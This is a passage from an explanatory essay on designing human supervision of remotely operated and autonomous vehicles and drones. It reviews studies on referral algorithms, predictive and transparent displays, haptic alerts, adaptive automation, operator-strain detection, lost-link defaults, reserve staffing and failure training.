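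Software can also rank requests or hold some back. Suppose three arrive almost together, and each takes 30 seconds to answer. The first comes from a drone that can hover for ten minutes, the second from one that can circle for five, and the third from a ground robot standing on a road with a truck 45 seconds away. If the supervisor answers them in order of arrival, the robot waits 90 seconds. If the software puts the shortest deadline first, the robot waits 30 seconds and both drones still get their answers in time. This works only if the robot has detected the truck. If it hasn't, its request looks routine and stays at the back of the queue.

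### Referring cases according to load

A more ambitious approach lets software decide which cases a person sees at all. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, developed an algorithm for sorting objects on a radar screen into hostile and non-hostile. It requires earlier measurements of how a person's accuracy changes with the number of cases. For each batch of objects, the software then does the following:

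1. It estimates the probability that each object is hostile.
2. It calculates the expected cost of its own best answer, given what a missed enemy and a false alarm would cost.
3. It assumes a number of cases for the person and calculates the expected cost of her answer at that load.
4. It subtracts her cost from its own to get the saving from referral, and selects the assumed number of objects with the largest savings.
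5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for every permitted number of cases and refers the set with the largest total saving.

The next table uses the penalties from the researchers' second experiment, 12 for a missed enemy and 8 for a false alarm. It assumes, for illustration, that with six cases the person recognizes 85% of hostile objects and mislabels 10% of the others as hostile.

| Estimated chance that the object is hostile | Cost if the software decides | Cost if the person decides | Saving from referral |
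|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| 70% | 2.40 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.75 | −1.35 |

The software therefore decides the clear cases itself and refers the doubtful ones. Suppose nine objects are at 40%, and that when she has nine cases she recognizes only 70% of hostile objects and mislabels 25% of the others. The saving per object falls to 2.16, so referring all nine saves 19.4, while referring six saves 21.6. The software refers six and decides the other three itself, even though all nine are equally doubtful.

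Kaza and colleagues first measured how accuracy changed when people had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. In a second experiment, 14 people provided usable data on 12 batches of 30 objects. Each batch appeared twice, once with the algorithm choosing which objects to refer to the person and once with seven objects chosen at random. The algorithm rarely referred more than nine objects, and its choices led to significantly lower average costs than random selection.

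Random referral is a weak baseline, however. Nobody in the experiment received a constant number of well-chosen cases, so the result doesn't show that adjusting the load helped. In the researchers' simulations, a version with a constant load did almost as well as the full algorithm. Kaza and colleagues note that a varying load may cause stress and fatigue, which is a reason to prefer the constant version.

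The accuracy measurements also have weaknesses. The researchers excluded ten of the 28 people in the first experiment for completing less than 55% of their tasks, and overload may affect these people most. Objects that participants didn't reach got a random label, so part of the fall in accuracy reflects unfinished work rather than poor judgment.

A more serious safety problem is that the software doesn't refer cases to the supervisor when it is confidently wrong. If it classifies a friendly aircraft as hostile with 95% confidence, she never reviews the case. Designers could send her a few high-confidence cases at random as a check, though this would add some workload.

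### Showing how old the information is

A supervisor judges better if she can see how old her information is. A map can show the age of each position beside it, with a circle around the area the robot could have reached since then.

Approvals can also carry the time of the picture they are based on. In the earlier road-crossing example, the robot had to start crossing within four seconds of the picture that showed an empty road. The robot could reject any approval based on an older picture. This protects against a late approval even if the supervisor doesn't know the link has slowed down.

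These aids need accurate clocks and the right time stamp. If a relay stamps a picture with the time it was forwarded instead of the time it was taken, a ten-minute-old scene will look new. A supervisor who has learned to rely on the displayed age may then be worse off than one who never had it.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display compensates for delay by showing where the vehicle should be now. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, tested one with 29 students who drove through a simulated town. The display multiplied speed by delay and drew a black extension of that length on the car. At 10 metres per second with a 150 ms delay, the extension is 1.5 metres long.

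People drove about as well with a 150 ms delay as with 50 ms, and the display brought no significant improvement in performance or workload. In one left turn across traffic, their hardest braking was 2.2 times as strong with the display as in the 50 ms condition. The researchers suggest this happened because the extension disappears when the car stops, and its return as the car moves off may make the driver think the car has gone too far.

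Earlier studies that Musicant and colleagues review found that predictive displays helped at longer delays. In Brudnak's simulation, a 500 ms delay reduced speed by 30% without a predictive display and by 9% with one. Deviation from the path rose by 148% without the display and by 60% with it. Each condition had only five runs. Dybvik and colleagues had 57 people manoeuvre a real ground vehicle into a marked spot with a 700 ms delay, and a predictive display improved their performance by 20%.

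Most of this evidence concerns steering. The display is less useful to a supervisor who approves requests, because it predicts the motion of her own vehicle but not that of others on the road, such as a child who runs out during the delay. Its predictions about the vehicle can also be wrong. *Vehicle Teleoperation*, a study of delay compensation, notes that displays based on a vehicle model become less accurate on slippery roads and in crosswinds, when drivers need them most.

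Generating a picture of the whole scene might help more, but available software isn't ready. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested five publicly released video models by using them to extend recordings of simulated driving by eight frames, or about half a second. No model was accurate, stable and fast enough at once, and one drifted towards a generic scene. The study didn't adapt the models to driving, so specially trained ones may do better. Even then, a generated picture of an empty road could mislead a supervisor more than an outdated camera image, because it looks current and doesn't show that the software has guessed.

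### Explaining the advice

Transparent automation shows how it reached its advice, so the supervisor can check it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether transparency helps people use both more and less reliable software. Their 193 participants each planned 120 missions. For each mission, software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the participant had 60 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The software was fully correct in 65% of missions for half of the participants and in 90% for the rest.

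Everyone saw the software's scores for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. Half also saw how it had calculated the scores, including which hazards it had taken into account. For example, a missing hazard symbol showed that the calculation left out a storm.

The fuller display cut the time people took to make a correct decision from 18.0 seconds to 13.5 and slightly lowered their workload. They also made better use of good advice, and their success rate rose from 88% to 94%. Success meant accepting a correct plan and correctly saying whether the information behind it was accurate. With the simpler display, people did worse when the software was less reliable, but with the fuller display they did not.

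The fuller display did not help people catch bad advice. With the more reliable software, they rejected 65% of wrong plans with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. They accepted about a third of the wrong plans even though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. Gegoff and colleagues think people may have looked at the explanation less carefully when the software was usually right. Each person with the reliable software saw at most 12 wrong plans, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the result agrees with research on complacency.

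The display gave reasons but no estimate of how likely the plan was to be wrong. A supervisor could use such an estimate to decide what to check. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the software marks 20 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. She can find most of the errors by checking 20 recommendations instead of 100. The other two errors become harder to catch, because the lack of a mark implies that they don't need checking.

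### Signals she can feel

Touch signals help supervisors notice things while their eyes are busy elsewhere. In a Cranfield University experiment on monitoring a car and a drone, Wang and colleagues gave the 18 participants a vest with 40 small vibration motors. A one-second vibration showed which direction another vehicle was approaching from. For the simulated drone, the back of the vest showed horizontal direction and the front showed whether the other aircraft was above or below.

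Participants worked with screens alone, the vest alone, or both. Their average self-rated awareness was:

| Interface | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

Both arrangements with the vest were significantly better than screens alone, and rated workload did not differ significantly. But the study had less than a 40% chance of detecting a workload difference of the observed size, so workload may still have increased slightly. Only screens and vest together significantly improved people's rated understanding.

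Oddly, people with the screens switched off felt more aware than people who could see the vehicles. The vest may have made a simple task clearer, or people may have rated themselves more highly because they had less to keep track of. Participants also reported where the vehicles had come from, but the researchers did not analyse how accurate these reports were, so the study does not show whether people with the screens off actually knew more.

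Each trial involved one vehicle and at most three hazards. With ten vehicles, the vest would also have to convey which one was in danger. Continuous sweeping vibrations had already confused people in pilot tests with several hazards. Over a slow link, the vibration would point to where the hazard used to be.

### Giving help when she needs it

Constant automated help can encourage supervisors to stop checking the machine's work. Adaptive automation instead changes how much the machine does in response to events, the supervisor's performance or signs of strain. This can protect the supervisor's ability to notice problems and make sound judgments.

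*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared constant and adaptive automated help in a simulated scouting mission. Participants identified targets seen from a drone, chose routes for a ground robot, answered radio messages and reported when a symbol moved on a map. In one condition, software always helped identify targets. In another, it helped only if the person had been missing too many changes on the map. Both kinds of help improved awareness and reduced workload compared with no help, but adaptive help led to significantly lower workload and better detection of changes than constant help.

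The trigger worked because the experimenters knew every change a person should have noticed. In a real mission, software that could detect what the supervisor had missed could simply alert her to it. A performance trigger also activates only after she has started to make mistakes.

### Estimating strain

Researchers therefore look for earlier signs. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* that network measurements show when a connection gets worse but not how much difficulty the operator has. In their simulation, six trained staff members took turns driving a car remotely, with 51 people as passengers. The good link had a round-trip latency below 50 ms, while the poor one had a varying latency that averaged 300 ms and lost 2% of the data.

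When another car cut in, operators on the poor link looked around more and made more large steering movements. Afterwards they scanned a narrower area than before, while those on the good link scanned a wider one. A model using signs like these, along with the car's movements and the passengers' reactions, correctly identified which link was in use 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

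This supports the claim only in part. The model detected a bad link, which network equipment can do directly and more accurately. The study had no separate measure of which operators were struggling, so it doesn't show that the model could tell a struggling operator from one who was coping on the same link. The researchers tested the model on new passengers but not on new operators. The most useful finding may be that operators' gaze was narrower after the event. Han and colleagues suggest telling operators clearly when the link has recovered, so that they look more widely again.

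People's own ratings are another possible trigger. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked 204 students in an air traffic simulation to rate their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. Students later caught fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust was above average. An earlier study by the same team had found that workload had no effect and that reactions slowed as trust rose. A threshold that works in one control room may therefore fail in another.

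### False detections and sudden changes of role

If overload is rare, the alarms from even a fairly good strain detector will often be false. Suppose the detector checks a supervisor 100 times in a shift, and she is overloaded at 5 of these checks. If it detects 80% of overloads and gives false alarms at 10% of the other checks, it will raise about 14 alarms, of which 4 are correct. If each alarm moves two drones to a colleague, about ten of the handovers will add to the colleague's work unnecessarily.

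Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, points out that the same change in heart rate or eye movement can come from high workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a loose sensor. Even correctly identifying the cause doesn't show that performance is about to suffer, and correctly predicting a decline doesn't show that a particular intervention will help. Vogl wants designers to establish each of these separately and to treat not intervening as a legitimate choice.

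In Vogl's hypothetical example, a pilot's body shows signs of effort during a landing approach, but she is flying steadily and the software does not intervene. Later her gaze narrows, her radio replies slow down and the aircraft begins to drift. The software then briefly postpones a minor reminder, but it doesn't take over the controls because the evidence is too weak to justify that. If the sensors fail, the software must not treat the failure as a sign that the pilot is fine. The scheme is sensible, but Vogl acknowledges that it is untested.

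Larger adjustments can leave a supervisor unsure what her job is. If software starts approving routine detours because her pulse has risen, she may think that a drone is still waiting for her approval. When she relaxes, the software hands the detours back, her pulse rises again and the cycle repeats. Designers can require each change to last several minutes, announce it clearly, or let her decide when to switch. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a research simulator whose software suggests automation when performance drops but lets the person turn it on. This leaves a supervisor in control of her role but gives her one more message to deal with when she is already overloaded.

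### Planning for lost contact

Once contact is lost, the supervisor cannot veto the machine's actions, whatever display or assistant they have. They have to decide before then what limits to set on area, time and permitted actions, and what the machine will do by default. The usual defaults are to stop, return or continue, and each can be dangerous.

| Machine | Stop | Return | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
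| Driverless car in a junction | Blocks traffic and perhaps an ambulance | Has to reverse or turn among other cars | Drives on without the answer it needed |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Can only circle until fuel runs low | May meet other aircraft on the way back | May enter airspace that has closed since take-off |
| Rescue robot in a mine | May block the only passage | May leave a trapped person unfound | May get stuck where nobody can help it |

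A lost-link rule with several stages is usually safer than a single default action. The car could leave the junction and then pull over, but this fails if it had requested help because it couldn't detect whether the way was clear. The aircraft could circle for five minutes in case the link recovers and then fly home. If four aircraft lose the same link, they may all arrive together, so each needs its own altitude.

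The robot could continue until it has just enough battery to return with a reserve. If the way back takes 20 minutes and the supervisor wants a ten-minute reserve, it has to turn around with 30 minutes of battery left. That calculation would be wrong if a rockfall blocked the route behind it.

Designers also have to decide how long a silence counts as lost contact. A robot that turns back whenever the link drops for two seconds may never reach its destination, but a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres if it waits two seconds before reacting. In war, an enemy who knows how a machine responds to lost contact can exploit that response, for instance by jamming search drones to send them home.

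It may help to show the supervisor in advance what the system will do by default. Musicant and colleagues describe a study by Graf and others of a display that showed a remotely driven car's predicted position and where it would stop if contact failed. With a 400 ms delay, the 32 participants reported less workload and hit fewer cones when changing lanes if they used the display, but they stopped farther from a target line. There was no other traffic, so the study didn't test whether the stopping place was safe.

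### Reserve staff for shared emergencies

Extra staff reduce the time a request waits before a supervisor notices it, and they relieve the pressure to answer in haste. In the earlier blackout example, requests rose to 65 a minute while the agents could answer 40, so the queue could grow by as many as 25 requests each minute without help. If reserves log on within five minutes, at most 125 requests will be waiting, but if they need half an hour, several hundred could be waiting.

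To be useful quickly, extra people must already have accounts, training for the type of question and a summary of the emergency. They should also work somewhere with a separate power supply and network. If the link to the vehicles is the bottleneck, extra people won't help, and the company has to withdraw vehicles or reduce the number of requests.

The case for reserves rests mostly on this kind of arithmetic, since Waymo has reported better staffing for major incidents but has not published a test of it. Reserves also join without knowing what has happened, and two of them may give conflicting orders to neighbouring vehicles. Assigning a second person to the same task may not help either. *Always in (partner) action*, a study of simulated flight, suggests that teamwork may improve performance only when people are in a suitable mental state.

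### Practising with failures

Training can help supervisors notice failures and judge them better by exposing them to ones they rarely see at work. If a machine gives wrong advice once in 500 cases and a supervisor handles 100 cases a shift, she sees about one error a week. A simulator can show her 20 in an afternoon and tell her immediately which ones she missed. The drills should include wrong advice as well as missing advice, because wrong advice does more harm. They should also include frozen video, late replies and a backlog after an outage.

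People expect trouble in a simulator, so good performance there may not carry over to a quiet night shift. Bainbridge's point about unforeseen faults and Parasuraman and Manzey's doubts about training are also reasons not to rely on drills alone.

An employer can partly get around this by planting harmless test cases in ordinary work, such as a recorded scene with a wrong recommendation. The results also provide measured values for calculating how many harmful actions a supervisor would stop. This requires many test cases, though. If she misses 6 of 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The software must also keep her test answers from ever reaching a real vehicle, and she must never be able to dismiss a real fault as a test.
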